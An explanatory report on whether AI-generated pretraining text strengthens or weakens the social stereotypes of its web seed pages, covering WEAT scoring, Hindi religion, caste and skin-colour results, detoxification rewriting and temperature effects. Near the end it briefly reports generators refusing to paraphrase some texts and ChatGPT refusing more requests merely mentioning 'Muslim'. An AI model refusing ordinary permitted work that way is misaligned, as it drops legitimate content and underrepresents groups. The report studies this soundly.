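# Social bias in AI-written pretraining text compared with the web pages it is made from

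## Synthetic pretraining text, its web sources and how bias is scored

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in training a large language model. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. Until recently, people had written almost all of that text, and developers collected it from the web. Developers now add synthetic pretraining data, which is text that another language model, the generator, has written for this purpose. The generator's prompt usually contains a web page or an extract of one, called the seed document. The generator can turn one seed into a textbook chapter, a blog post, a story or an article in the voice of an invented person.

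Web pages contain stereotypes about women and men, castes, religions and regions. A generator that rewrites the pages may strengthen, weaken or preserve those stereotypes, and the next model is trained on the rewritten text.

### Why developers generate text, and how much of it

Developers generate pretraining text mainly because larger models need more data and good web text is limited. Repeating the same text four times or more brings diminishing returns, according to *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024). *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI team, 2025) calls the limit on web data the "data wall", though DatologyAI sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the remedy. Much web text is also noisy, and the same paper puts conversational text at only 2.7% of web data, although chat is a major use of the finished models.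 The shortage is far worse for many languages. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world but is not among the top 20 in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most training corpora, according to *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025). That project generated 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages to help fill the gap.

Synthetic text has since become common in pretraining. The DatologyAI team list Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers reported using rephrased text or gaining from it. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity model family, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. The largest model in the family trained on 17 trillion tokens in all. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi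 and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as a "standard component" of training and shows that generating it can now take much less compute. The paper's dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens and took about 14,700 GPU hours with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, while REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, took roughly 352,000 GPU hours with a 70-billion-parameter generator.

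Developers rarely train on synthetic text alone. Niklaus and colleagues got better results from an even mixture of synthetic and web text than from synthetic text by itself, for all four formats they tried. Models are therefore usually trained on both web text and its rewritten counterpart, and the web text dilutes any change in stereotypes in the synthetic half.

Niklaus and colleagues ranked prompts and generators on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning, mathematics and similar skills, and the DatologyAI team used fourteen benchmarks of a similar sort. None of these benchmarks tests social bias, so neither team selected for or against any effect the favored prompts have on stereotypes.

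### From one web extract to several documents

C4, a widely used web corpus, contains a short notice for a survey on stress at work. The survey is voluntary, the answers will be stored anonymously, only people with some work experience should fill it in, and a link leads to versions in other languages. Maini and colleagues print this notice beside two rephrasings by Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first, in the style of Wikipedia, repeats the points in stiffer prose but mistakenly calls the answers "confidential", which is a weaker promise than anonymity. The second turns the notice into five questions with answers.

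Manoj and colleagues publish looser prompts that follow the approach of Cosmopedia, an English dataset. Their textbook prompt calls for an "extensive and detailed course unit" for college students that develops each concept in depth and includes specific, practical examples. Given the survey notice, a generator would have to write about occupational stress in general, perhaps its causes or how researchers measure it. Almost none of that is in the notice, so the content would come from what the generator learned in training.

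For a blog post, the prompt specifies a conversational tone, "fresh perspectives and deeper analysis", and examples, anecdotes or personal experiences. The story prompts are even looser. One of them, for young children, sets a length of three to five paragraphs and requires some basic science, a dialogue and a final twist that does not resolve as hoped. The generator does not have to cover everything in the seed, which is "there just for inspiration".

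The prompt for a persona article contains a persona as well as the seed text. The persona is a one- or two-sentence description of someone, such as a young software engineer from Bangalore who codes all day and goes to the gym at night. The generator has to write as that person, about a subject that matters to such a person in India, and use examples that include Indian customs and circumstances.

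The survey notice mentions no man or woman, no religion and no particular job. An anecdote or story needs a person under stress, so the generator has to supply that person's name, occupation and, in most languages, sex. If the exhausted nurse is a woman and her manager is a man, the association came from the generator or the prompt, not the seed. A seed that describes a nurse leaves less to invent, but the generator may still add colleagues, patients and relatives.

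The textbook and blog prompts also forbid phrases such as "in the above extract", so a finished document contains no reference to its source. Comparing the two requires a record of which seed went into which prompt.

### How closely each method follows its seed

Translation stays closest to the seed because only the language changes, but the generator sometimes has to add information that the seed leaves out. For example, translating "the nurse arrived" into Hindi requires a masculine or feminine verb ending, although the English does not give the nurse's sex.

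Maini and colleagues introduced rephrasing for pretraining under the name WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training). They had a model fine-tuned to follow instructions paraphrase each passage from C4 in one of four styles: in words a toddler would understand, in the style of Wikipedia, in terse and scholarly language, or as questions and answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because longer ones tended to lose information when rephrased. They then trained new models on equal parts original and rephrased text. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.4% for one trained only on the original text, and they estimated that training was about three times faster.

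WRAP is based on the premise that rephrasing changes a text's style but not its information. Maini and colleagues took the first 1,000 samples and showed that each rephrasing was closer in meaning to its original than two random passages, or the two halves of a single passage, were to each other. They conclude that the generator adds no information, but two of their printed examples contain additions. In one, a recipe for turkey burgers breaks off just after the spices go into the meat, and the rephrased version adds cooking instructions of five minutes a side in the skillet and another two or three under the broiler. In another, a car review is cut off at "rated 8.4 by The", and the rephrased version completes the reviewer's name, The Car Connection. Additions of this size would hardly affect an average similarity over a thousand pairs, and replacing "the doctor" with "he" or "she" would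 be an even smaller change.

Expansion lets the generator add far more of its own content than rephrasing does. The best-known open example is Cosmopedia, which Hugging Face released in 2024. Its second version contains over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, about 27 billion tokens in total, which the open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct wrote from prompts derived from web material. The DatologyAI team classes Cosmopedia with text that a model creates from scratch. They argue for rephrasing partly on the grounds that such text inherits the generator's knowledge and biases, but they don't measure the biases. The *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025) describes a Chinese counterpart that takes its seeds from an online encyclopedia, a question-and-answer site and technical blogs, because general web text contained too many advertisements. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025)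 uses a method with an even looser link to web pages, in which the only web material in the prompt is a set of keywords drawn at random from Common Crawl.

The most extreme methods leave the web page out of the prompt. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, built PersonaHub, a collection of a billion personas, to vary what a model writes by giving it a different persona each time. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a model can derive a persona from a web text or from an existing persona, using a relationship between the two people. In persona-only generation, the model writes the article from the persona description alone, so the original page can influence it only through a sentence or two about an imaginary person.

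Developers can also intervene on bias at this stage, and not always in one direction. Manoj and colleagues had a model write new Indian personas from existing ones. They told it both to adopt the original persona's "potential biases" and to keep the new descriptions gender-neutral, especially for teachers, chefs and healthcare workers.

Length gives a rough idea of how much the generator has to add. The table's figure for rephrasing comes from *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). Its Wikipedia-style rewrites were capped at 1,024 tokens and averaged 708, while the web documents in the source corpus averaged 1,243. The other figures are average word counts from Manoj and colleagues.

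| Method | What the prompt contains | Length of output relative to input |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The full text | 1.18 |
| Rephrasing | The full text, or a passage of it | 0.57 |
| Expansion | An extract, as topic or inspiration | 1.93 (children's story) to 3.45 (how-to article) |
| Persona only | A description of one or two sentences | 7.25 |

Rephrasing can shorten a text, so it may remove stereotyped passages as well as add them. The ratios do not measure how much of an expanded text comes from the seed. A story just twice as long as its seed may keep only the topic.

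### Three kinds of social bias in a corpus

The word "bias" covers several properties of a text collection, and generation can push them in different directions.

Stereotypical association is the tendency of words for a social group to appear near words for a trait or role. A corpus has it if "she" appears near "kitchen" and "he" near "salary" more often than the reverse, even if every sentence is harmless. It can't be found by reading one document because it is a pattern in word counts across the whole corpus.

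Unequal presence means that a corpus covers some groups more than others. If it mentions three men for every woman, or discusses one religion at length and another hardly ever, a model trained on it has less text from which to learn about the underrepresented group. This can happen without any stereotype, for example if the few women in the corpus are surgeons and judges.

Hostile or demeaning language, such as slurs, insults and claims that a group is inferior, is the most visible kind of social bias. It is also the easiest to filter out, because word lists and classifiers can catch much of it in individual documents.

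A generator trained to avoid offensive output might turn a forum thread that abuses a minority as criminals into a sober textbook passage on crime in the minority's neighborhoods. This would remove the insults but keep the link between the group and crime, perhaps in a form that a quality filter will now accept. A generator instructed to write diverse characters might add many women to a page about hospitals, all of them nurses. Men and women would then appear in more equal numbers, but the association between women and nursing would be stronger. A finding that generated text is "less biased" therefore means little unless one knows whether the researchers measured offensive language, how often each group appears, or what each group is associated with.

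### Amplification and dampening

Amplification means that the generated text has a higher bias score than its own seed documents under the same measure; dampening means that it has a lower one. If B is the measure, S the set of seeds and G the text generated from them, the quantity of interest is

B(G) − B(S)

A positive result means amplification and a negative result means dampening, as long as the scores have the same sign. If a score falls from 0.3 to −0.5, the stereotype has reversed and become stronger, so it would be odd to call the change dampening.

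S has to be the seeds used in the prompts, not the web at large. Developers choose seeds, often with a classifier that selects for educational pages, and that choice may raise or lower the bias score before any text is generated. Comparing Cosmopedia-style text with a random crawl would mix the effect of selecting seeds with the effect of generating text from them.

Amplification in this sense also does not depend on how the text compares with the world. Suppose women make up 90% of a country's nurses, 80% of the nurses whose sex is given in the seeds, and 88% of those in the generated text. The generator has amplified the association between women and nursing, but it has also brought the text closer to the country's actual figure. If the share in the generated text were 70%, the generator would have dampened the association and moved the text further from that figure. Some readers will want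 a corpus to mirror the world, and others will want it to be more even-handed than the world is. Comparing the text with its seeds does not settle that dispute, because it shows only what the generator did to the material it received.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is the most important measure for directly comparing seeds and generated text. It measures only stereotypical association, so a corpus that rarely mentions women can score zero, as can one that is equally abusive toward everyone.

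The test uses word embeddings, which give each word in a corpus a vector, or list of numbers, so that words found in similar contexts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. To compare two corpora, researchers train separate vectors on each and look up the same words in both.

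WEAT uses four lists of words. X and Y are the target words, for instance words for careers and words for family life. A and B are the attribute words, for instance male and female terms. For a single target word w, the association is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

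The WEAT score adds up these associations for the words in X and subtracts the total for the words in Y:

score = Σ s(x, A, B) over all x in X − Σ s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

The effect size replaces the two totals with averages, and divides the gap by the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, of all the target words taken together:

effect size = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y

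(Manoj and colleagues print this second formula with the totals above the line, but the values they report come out only with the averages.)

The smallest possible case has one word in each list. In this example, the targets are "engineer" and "nurse", the attributes are "he" and "she", and the cosines are invented. "Engineer" has a similarity of 0.40 to "he" and 0.30 to "she", so its association is 0.10. "Nurse" has similarities of 0.25 and 0.45, so its association is −0.20. The score is 0.10 − (−0.20) = 0.30. The mean of the two associations is −0.05 and each lies 0.15 from it, so the standard deviation is 0.15 and the effect size is 0.30 / 0.15 = 2.

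The effect size of 2 does not depend on the particular cosines. If the associations had been 0.01 and −0.01, the score would have shrunk to 0.02 but the effect size would still be 2, because with one word on each side the standard deviation is always half the gap. For longer lists of equal length, the standard deviation is at least half the gap between the two averages, and more than half if the associations vary within a list, so the effect size cannot exceed 2. (Lists of unequal length can push it a little higher, and the sample version of the standard deviation lowers it slightly.) An effect size near 2 means that the two lists separate cleanly, with little variation inside each, though the distance between them may be tiny.

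The score is not capped at 2. It reflects the size of the differences in similarity and grows with the number of target words, so scores from lists of different lengths are not comparable.

With two target words on each side the two numbers can part ways. These are invented associations for a set of seeds and the text generated from them, where positive values lean toward "he":

| | Seeds | Generated text |
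|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| manager | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| nurse | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| receptionist | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| WEAT score | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Effect size | 1.41 | 2.00 |

In the seeds, "engineer" and "nurse" lean strongly, while "manager" and "receptionist" do not lean at all. In the generated text, all four words lean weakly. The score has halved, which counts as dampening, but the effect size has risen to its maximum, which counts as amplification. Both figures are correct, because the strong stereotypes have faded and a faint one has spread to the two words that were neutral. A study that reports only one figure would miss one of these changes. There are also doubts about how far scores from separately trained embeddings can be compared.

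## The case that generation weakens the biases of its sources

The argument that generation weakens stereotypes is that most generators have been trained to avoid offensive writing, so a hostile web page may lose its hostility when a generator rewrites it. The main evidence is a comparison of Hindi web pages with text generated from them, in which every published bias score fell.

### Why rewriting might remove bias

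The generator is usually an instruction-tuned model, meaning that its developer trained it after pretraining to follow requests and give answers that human raters find acceptable. This training discourages slurs and hostile claims about groups, so when a source page is abusive, the model should keep the subject and drop the abuse.

The requested style can also weaken bias. For BhashaKritika, Manoj and colleagues used a textbook prompt that tells the generator to write in an academic, professional tone and not to focus on irrelevant information in the web extract. If an online discussion of irrigation includes a sneer at a neighboring caste, a generator following these instructions would have reason to leave it out of a course unit on irrigation.

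Expansion may also dilute a stereotype without removing it. With seeds in Indian languages, the average document grew from 186 to 460 words. Suppose a seed mentions a mosque only because a riot broke out beside it. A longer text on the same town may also describe the mosque's architecture or its school. The word "mosque" then appears in more kinds of context, and its vector moves away from words for violence even if the text still mentions the riot.

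Some evidence for the first of these mechanisms comes from a related task. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and human writers the same Wikipedia plot summaries of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States. The human writers read plots of their own country's films and wrote down social norms that the plots brought to mind, such as that it is immoral to have an affair while married. GPT-4o wrote five norms per plot under each of two prompts, one of which told it to answer as someone from that country. Five other people from the country then rated each norm for accuracy, cultural specificity and whether it reinforced a stereotype. The raters found most norms free of stereotypes, but the human-written ones were significantly more stereotypical than GPT-4o's.

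The comparison shows a generator writing less stereotypical text than people do from the same material, but it does not measure dampening as defined earlier, because it does not compare the generated text with the plots themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from safety training, that people may be relaxed about stereotypes of their own group, or that GPT-4o may have less knowledge of each culture. The ratings fit the last explanation fairly well. GPT-4o's norms were more generic than the human ones, and across all the norms, those more specific to a culture also tended to be more stereotypical (a correlation of 0.46). GPT-4o's text may therefore be less stereotypical partly because it is more generic, which would be a real drawback in a corpus meant to teach a model about Indian life.

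Liu and colleagues also argue that GPT-4's stereotypes are hidden rather than removed. They took 338 norms that touched on strong stereotypes and asked the model to rate its agreement with each as a person from a given country. For the norm "It is bad to work all of the time", it predicted that a Chinese person would disagree, although the Chinese raters moderately agreed. This objection matters less for pretraining data than for a chatbot, because the next model learns from the generator's text, which doesn't contain the stereotypes that stay hidden. However, prompts that ask the generator to write as a particular kind of person resemble the ones that revealed the hidden stereotypes.

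### The comparison of Hindi seeds and generated text

Manoj and colleagues at the Indian AI company Krutrim released their study of the BhashaKritika corpus in November 2025 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. After filtering, about 383 billion of the corpus's tokens came from prompts built on English web pages, 63 billion from prompts built on pages in Indian languages, and 55 billion from translations of Cosmopedia. Most of the rest came from personas. Google's Gemma-3 and the company's own Krutrim-2 generated the Hindi text. Manoj and colleagues expect a mixture of generators to reduce the biases peculiar to any one model, but they did not test this.

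Manoj and colleagues compared bias by computing WEAT scores on Hindi source documents and on the text generated from them, using word vectors from FastText. They compiled native word lists by hand. Such lists matter because English ones would miss most Indian stereotypes.

For religion, words such as "mosque", "Koran" and "hijab" stand for Islam, and words such as "temple", "Gita" and "Diwali" stand for Hinduism. The negative traits include "terrorist" and "violent", and the positive ones include "peaceful" and "kind". For caste, the lists contrast names such as Chamar, Valmiki and Paswan with upper-caste surnames such as Sharma, Mishra and Tiwari, and the traits include "beggar" and "respected". The dimension the paper calls race is about skin color and contrasts words for dark and fair complexions, with traits such as "ugly" and "attractive".

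| Dimension | Effect size, seeds | Effect size, generated | WEAT score, seeds | WEAT score, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 0.93 |
| Caste | 1.11 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Skin color | 1.46 | 1.29 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

A positive figure means the stereotype runs in the expected direction, against Islam, marginalized castes or dark skin. Both measures fell on all three dimensions, with the largest drop for caste, at 36% on each measure. For religion, the effect size fell by 20% and the score by 31%. For skin color, the effect size fell by 12% and the score by about 3%. Manoj and colleagues conclude that their synthetic data "has lower biases" than the source web data.

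The generated text was still far from neutral. Its effect sizes for religion and skin color remained above about 1.0, which Manoj and colleagues treat as a sign of strong stereotyping.

The researchers scored five dimensions of bias in the generated text but compared only three with the source, leaving out gender and region. The missing gender comparison matters most because career words leaned toward men in every style of generated text they scored. They say the religion figures come from textbook-style data but don't name a style for caste or skin color, so the table can't show whether stories or blog posts would differ from the source in the same way.

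The comparison also covers only a small part of the corpus. Hindi word lists can score only Hindi text, so the seed pages must have been in Hindi. Most of BhashaKritika was generated from English pages, and a generator that reads an English page and writes in Hindi might treat stereotypes differently because it has to choose the Hindi names, insults and honorifics itself.

Some of the fall may be due to filtering rather than generation. Manoj and colleagues credit the improvement to their "pipeline", which includes filters after the generator. One filter rejects any document that contains a word from a list of obscene or otherwise unsuitable terms, and it flagged about 1% of the Hindi output. They do not say whether the scored text had already passed through the filters. If it had, removing even 1% of documents could explain some of the fall, because violent and abusive words are rare and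 may be concentrated in those documents.

### Which associations became weaker

A WEAT score is a sum over individual words, and Manoj and colleagues published each word's value before and after generation. The score can therefore be split into subtotals for hostile and favorable words. The subtotals below are not in the paper but are sums of its rounded values, and together they match the published scores to within 0.03.

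| Link | Seeds | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile words with Islam | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Favorable words with Hinduism | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Unpleasant words with marginalized castes | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Pleasant words with upper castes | −0.11 | 0.23 |
| Dark complexions with negative words | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Fair complexions with positive words | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The two rows for each dimension add up to its WEAT score. Each link is measured relative to the other group, so a value of zero for hostile words would mean those words are equally close to Islam and Hinduism.

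For religion, nearly all the weakening happened among the hostile words, whose link with Islam fell by half. "Extremist" fell from 0.22 to 0.12 and "terrorist" from 0.11 to 0.05. All ten hostile words leaned toward Islam in the seeds, but "aggressive", "fierce" and "hateful" leaned slightly toward Hinduism in the generated text. As a group, the favorable words barely changed. "Tolerant" moved toward Islam, but "kind" and "sacred" moved further toward Hinduism.

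We would expect this from a generator that avoids hostile claims but otherwise follows its sources. It links mosques with terrorism less often than the sources do, but nothing in its training prompts it to give mosques a larger share of the positive descriptions. A model trained on the generated text would be exposed to less open hostility toward Islam but the same surplus of praise for Hinduism.

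For caste, all ten unpleasant words moved away from the marginalized castes, and the total fell by two thirds, but eight of the ten pleasant words moved toward the upper castes. "Capable" leaned toward marginalized castes in the seeds (0.07) and toward upper castes in the generated text (−0.06). As a group, the pleasant words went from slightly favoring the marginalized castes to favoring the upper ones.

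Since 18 of the 20 words moved the same way, something other than politeness probably caused the shift. The generator may have often used common surnames such as Sharma for the people in its examples. Upper-caste names would then appear in passages on every subject, while a name such as Chamar would appear only in passages about caste. That would associate both good and bad traits more closely with the upper castes. WEAT cancels a shift that both lists share, so the score fell by only 0.30 although the unpleasant words moved by about 0.63.

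Dividing the ten unpleasant words into two groups supports the proposed mechanism more clearly. Three of them ("untouchable", "of low caste" and "backward caste") name a caste position, and a sober textbook on Indian society would need such terms. The other seven, such as "ignorant", "filthy" and "servant", are insults or refer to poverty and menial work. The link between these seven words and the marginalized castes fell from 0.48 to −0.04. The link for the three status terms fell only from 0.47 to 0.36, about as much as the link for the pleasant words changed. The generators seem to have dropped the contempt but kept the description of caste. However, this grouping was made after the fact and covers only ten words, so the mechanism still needs to be tested in further work.

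The skin color bias hardly weakened. Words for fair complexions became less closely linked to positive words, but words for dark complexions moved closer to negative ones, so the gap between the two lists barely changed. *Sanvla*, an everyday Hindi word for a dusky complexion, went from leaning very slightly positive to very slightly negative. The effect size still fell because the individual values became more spread out.

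The lists account for part of the skin-color score. The "fair" list includes "beautiful", which is bound to be close to a positive word such as "attractive" regardless of any complexion bias in the corpus. The "dark" list includes a word that usually means "dirty". Without these two words, the score would be slightly higher in the generated text (0.57) than in the seeds (0.54).

A preference for fair skin may be harder for a generator to avoid than religious hostility because people often express that preference as a compliment. Praise for a "glowing" face would not offend a rater. If so, safety training would remove biases that people state as insults and leave those they state politely.

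The doubts about comparing separately trained vectors apply to all of these changes.

### Reversing a stereotype on purpose

Developers can also try to reduce bias by editing the generated text, rather than relying on the generator's habits. Manoj and colleagues tried this for religious bias in their Hindi textbook-style data. They looked for passages where Islamic terms appeared with negative traits or Hindu terms with positive ones, and picked around 20 for each target term. A language model then wrote replacements in which Islam appeared with positive traits and Hinduism with negative ones. The researchers replaced the old passages with the new ones and retrained the word vectors.

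The effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29 and the WEAT score from 1.11 to 1.03. Another sample of the study's textbook-style text scored 1.01 with no intervention, so the two untreated samples differed by at least as much as the treatment changed the score. With the twenty terms that the paper lists, the change would have involved only about 400 passages. An effect of any size from so few replacements is encouraging, and Manoj and colleagues call the method scalable.

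According to the published word values, about three quarters of the fall in the score came from favorable words, with "kind", "respectable" and "devout" all moving toward Islam. The total link between Islam and hostile words hardly changed, falling from 0.44 to 0.42, and the values for "extremist" and "radical" fell by only 0.001 each. Generation from Hindi seeds instead weakened the hostile links and left the favorable ones unchanged. In principle, the two methods could complement each other.

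An obvious objection to the method is that it makes another group the target. A textbook passage that presents Hinduism as violent is no fairer than one that presents Islam that way, and it may be just as false. The substitution still improves the WEAT score because WEAT measures only the difference between the groups, not the total hostility.

*AfriStereo* (2025), a project on stereotypes in Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal, includes a synthetic dataset that pairs each negative stereotype with a positive account of the same group, so no other group has to take on the negative trait. The positive account of Fulani herders, who are often stereotyped as aggressive, calls them "patient, resilient caretakers of the land". The dataset is meant for detecting bias and for debiasing experiments, and it does not show what effect such sentences would have in a pretraining corpus. The Hindi trial suggests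 that little would be lost by leaving out the negative half of each pair, since most of the measured change came from the favorable words. Still, the positive accounts also generalize about whole groups, and thousands of them would replace hostile stereotypes with flattering ones.

### Rewriting toxic text before training

Other projects use generation to clean a corpus of harmful language. The usual alternative is to delete the offending documents, but this also deletes any useful information they contain. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3.1 to rewrite unsafe pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, as explanations of the risks involved. The resulting dataset has over 100 billion tokens. According to a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), this technique keeps the facts but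 frames the material as risky or inappropriate to act on. The same program also turns the most harmful examples into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why.

These projects mainly address harmful content in general, including dangerous instructions, so a lower rate of harmful answers would not by itself show a change in stereotypes. *Safety Pretraining* requires each sentence of a rewritten page to be safe when read in isolation, and a stereotypical association can meet that standard.

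In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting on hate speech directed at social groups. They used the parts of a public dataset of hateful statements that concern gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They aimed to replace the toxic wording in each statement while keeping as much of the meaning as possible.

Their method combines two models. The first is an ordinary language model with instructions to rewrite the statement without toxicity. The second is a small model that they fine-tuned on the hate speech itself, so that it predicts hateful wording well. At every step of the rewriting, both models assign a probability to each possible next token. The method measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, calls this difference δ, and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

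α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

It then finds the tokens that the hateful model favors most relative to the first model, and lowers their scores before the first model picks the next token. A larger α penalizes more tokens, and each more heavily. When the models' predictions nearly match, the sentence is probably harmless at that point and the method changes little.

The system produces several versions of each statement at different levels of randomness and keeps the one with the best combined score. In the main experiment, freedom from toxicity and closeness to the original counted equally:

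combined score = 0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity to the original

Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten text and gave them prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic statements about various groups. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which a toxicity classifier flagged at least one. Disability was not among the categories in the rewritten text, so the disability prompts test whether the effect carries over to another kind of abuse.

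| Model | Rewritten categories, before | Rewritten categories, after | Disability, before | Disability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

These reductions are large, but the "before" figures come from the original models with no extra training. The table includes no model fine-tuned on the unrewritten hate speech, so it does not separate the effect of rewriting the text from the effect of additional training. The same classifier, Detoxify, also both selected among the rewritten versions and scored the finished models, so some of the improvement may be specific to what Detoxify detects.

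Another experiment tests whether a generator cleans up its sources without special measures. When Shao and colleagues used only the rewriting instruction, with a 3-billion-parameter generator and no second model, the figure for GPT2-XL fell from 0.54 to 0.48. Adding the penalty on hateful tokens brought it down to 0.26, so the instruction to be inoffensive did little by itself with a small generator. Larger generators removed more toxicity, and with a 7-billion-parameter model the penalty made almost no difference. Generator size matters for pretraining data because some developers use even smaller generators, as with FinePhrase.

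Rewriting also had drawbacks. The fine-tuned models wrote less varied text. The share of distinct word pairs in GPT2-XL's output, for example, fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, dropped by one to four percentage points. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can weaken sarcasm and emotional force. In a pretraining corpus, it could weaken the anger in people's accounts of discrimination they have faced.

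The results do not show that stereotypical association decreased, and the method may even help preserve it. Half of the combined score measures closeness in meaning to the original, so a polite restatement of a demeaning claim can score well on both halves.

Generators refuse to rewrite some text. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a project that paraphrased toxic statements with GPT-4o mini, chosen because the larger GPT-4o refused more often. Some statements still kept triggering refusals, and the researchers removed them from the corpus. This reduces the amount of abuse, but it can also reduce how often a group is mentioned. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that ChatGPT refused more requests when the prompt merely contained the word "Muslim". If a generator treats seed documents the same way, the corpus will lose ordinary pages about Muslims along with the hostile ones.

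## The case that generation strengthens them or adds new ones

A generator can strengthen a stereotype even if it removes every insult from its source pages, because it has to supply names, jobs and other details that the pages leave out. It fills all these gaps from one set of probabilities, whereas thousands of web writers fill them in different ways. A typical character, such as a female nurse, can therefore appear far more often than in the source pages. The probabilities come from the generator's own training, so they can also add biases that the source pages did not have.

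### How the likeliest choice gains ground

A generator assigns a probability to each possible next token and then draws one at random. Temperature is a setting that tilts this draw toward the likelier tokens when it is below 1 and evens out the chances when it is above 1. In a choice between two words with probabilities p and 1 − p, the first word's chance of selection at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

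Suppose the generator gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" 0.2 when a story first refers to a nurse. At temperature 1, 80% of the nurses in the stories are women. At 0.7 the share is about 88%, and at 0.5 it is about 94%. If the generator always takes the most likely word, which is the limit as the temperature approaches 0, every nurse is a woman. A generator that has learned the 80% figure perfectly from its sources will therefore exaggerate it at any temperature below 1.

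The leading option can gain even more when there are many options. If one surname has a probability of 10% and ninety others have 1% each, the first surname's share rises to about 23% at temperature 0.7 and 53% at 0.5.

Filling in details that the seeds leave out can affect bias even at temperature 1. Suppose 1,000 seeds mention a nurse, but only 300 indicate the nurse's sex, and 240 of those 300 nurses are women. The generator keeps the sex given in those 300 and assigns one to the other 700 nurses. At temperature 0.5, it makes about 660 of the 700 women, which raises the overall share of women from 80% to 90%. At temperature 1, the share stays at 80%, but the number of documents with a female nurse grows from 240 to 800. Word vectors trained on the new text could then show a stronger link between "nurse" and "she" because the two words appear together more often.

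This argument applies only to details that the seed page leaves open. If the page introduces a nurse called David, "he" becomes nearly certain and the temperature hardly matters. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many such details a typical seed leaves open. Most of the experiments use prompts much shorter than a web page, which probably leave more of them open.

### News written from headlines

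For *Bias of AI-generated content* (2024), Fang, Che and colleagues collected 8,629 articles that The New York Times and Reuters published between December 2022 and April 2023. They gave each headline to seven models and asked for a news article with that title. The models ranged from GPT-2 and Grover, a 2019 model built for news, to an early version of ChatGPT. Newer models have long since replaced them.

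For each article, the researchers counted female words such as "she" and "mother" and male words such as "he" and "father", and calculated the female share. They did the same for words linked to White, Black and Asian people, including 27,453 names of individuals whose race they looked up on Wikipedia. Their main bias score is the average gap between a generated article's share and the original's. For gender, the average gap was 15 percentage points for ChatGPT and 32 for GPT-2.

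This score counts a gap in either direction, so an article that gives women more space than the original raises it as much as one that gives them less. Fang and colleagues therefore also counted the articles in which the female share fell. It fell in 56.6% of ChatGPT's articles and 73.9% of Grover's. They conclude that all seven models are biased against women.

However, these percentages leave out originals with no female words, which can only gain them. The published averages can be used to calculate the net change across all pairs. Multiplying the average gap by the number of pairs gives the total movement, and subtracting the falls leaves the rises. The net changes for gender below were calculated this way and are not in the paper, while the figures for race are the paper's own. All values are percentage points.

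| Model | Average gap in female share, either direction | Net change in female share | Net change in share of words linked to Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 24.1 | −7.3 | −11.7 |
| GPT-2 | 32.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) | 18.6 | +1.2 | −4.1 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 16.9 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| ChatGPT | 15.4 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| Cohere | 19.7 | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 23.0 | −0.4 | −2.8 |

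Apart from Grover, the models raised the female share about as much as they lowered it. Individual articles differed a good deal from their originals, but some of that difference is noise. ChatGPT's articles averaged 292 words, compared with 675 for the originals, and a few pronouns can change the share a lot in a short article.

The evidence on race is stronger because those averages already cover every pair. All seven models reduced the share of words linked to Black people and increased the share linked to White people, and every change was statistically significant. The share linked to Black people fell by about two to four points in every model except Grover. A plausible cause is that a generator given only a headline must fill in the people in the article, and the names it is most likely to choose are those that appear most often in its training text.

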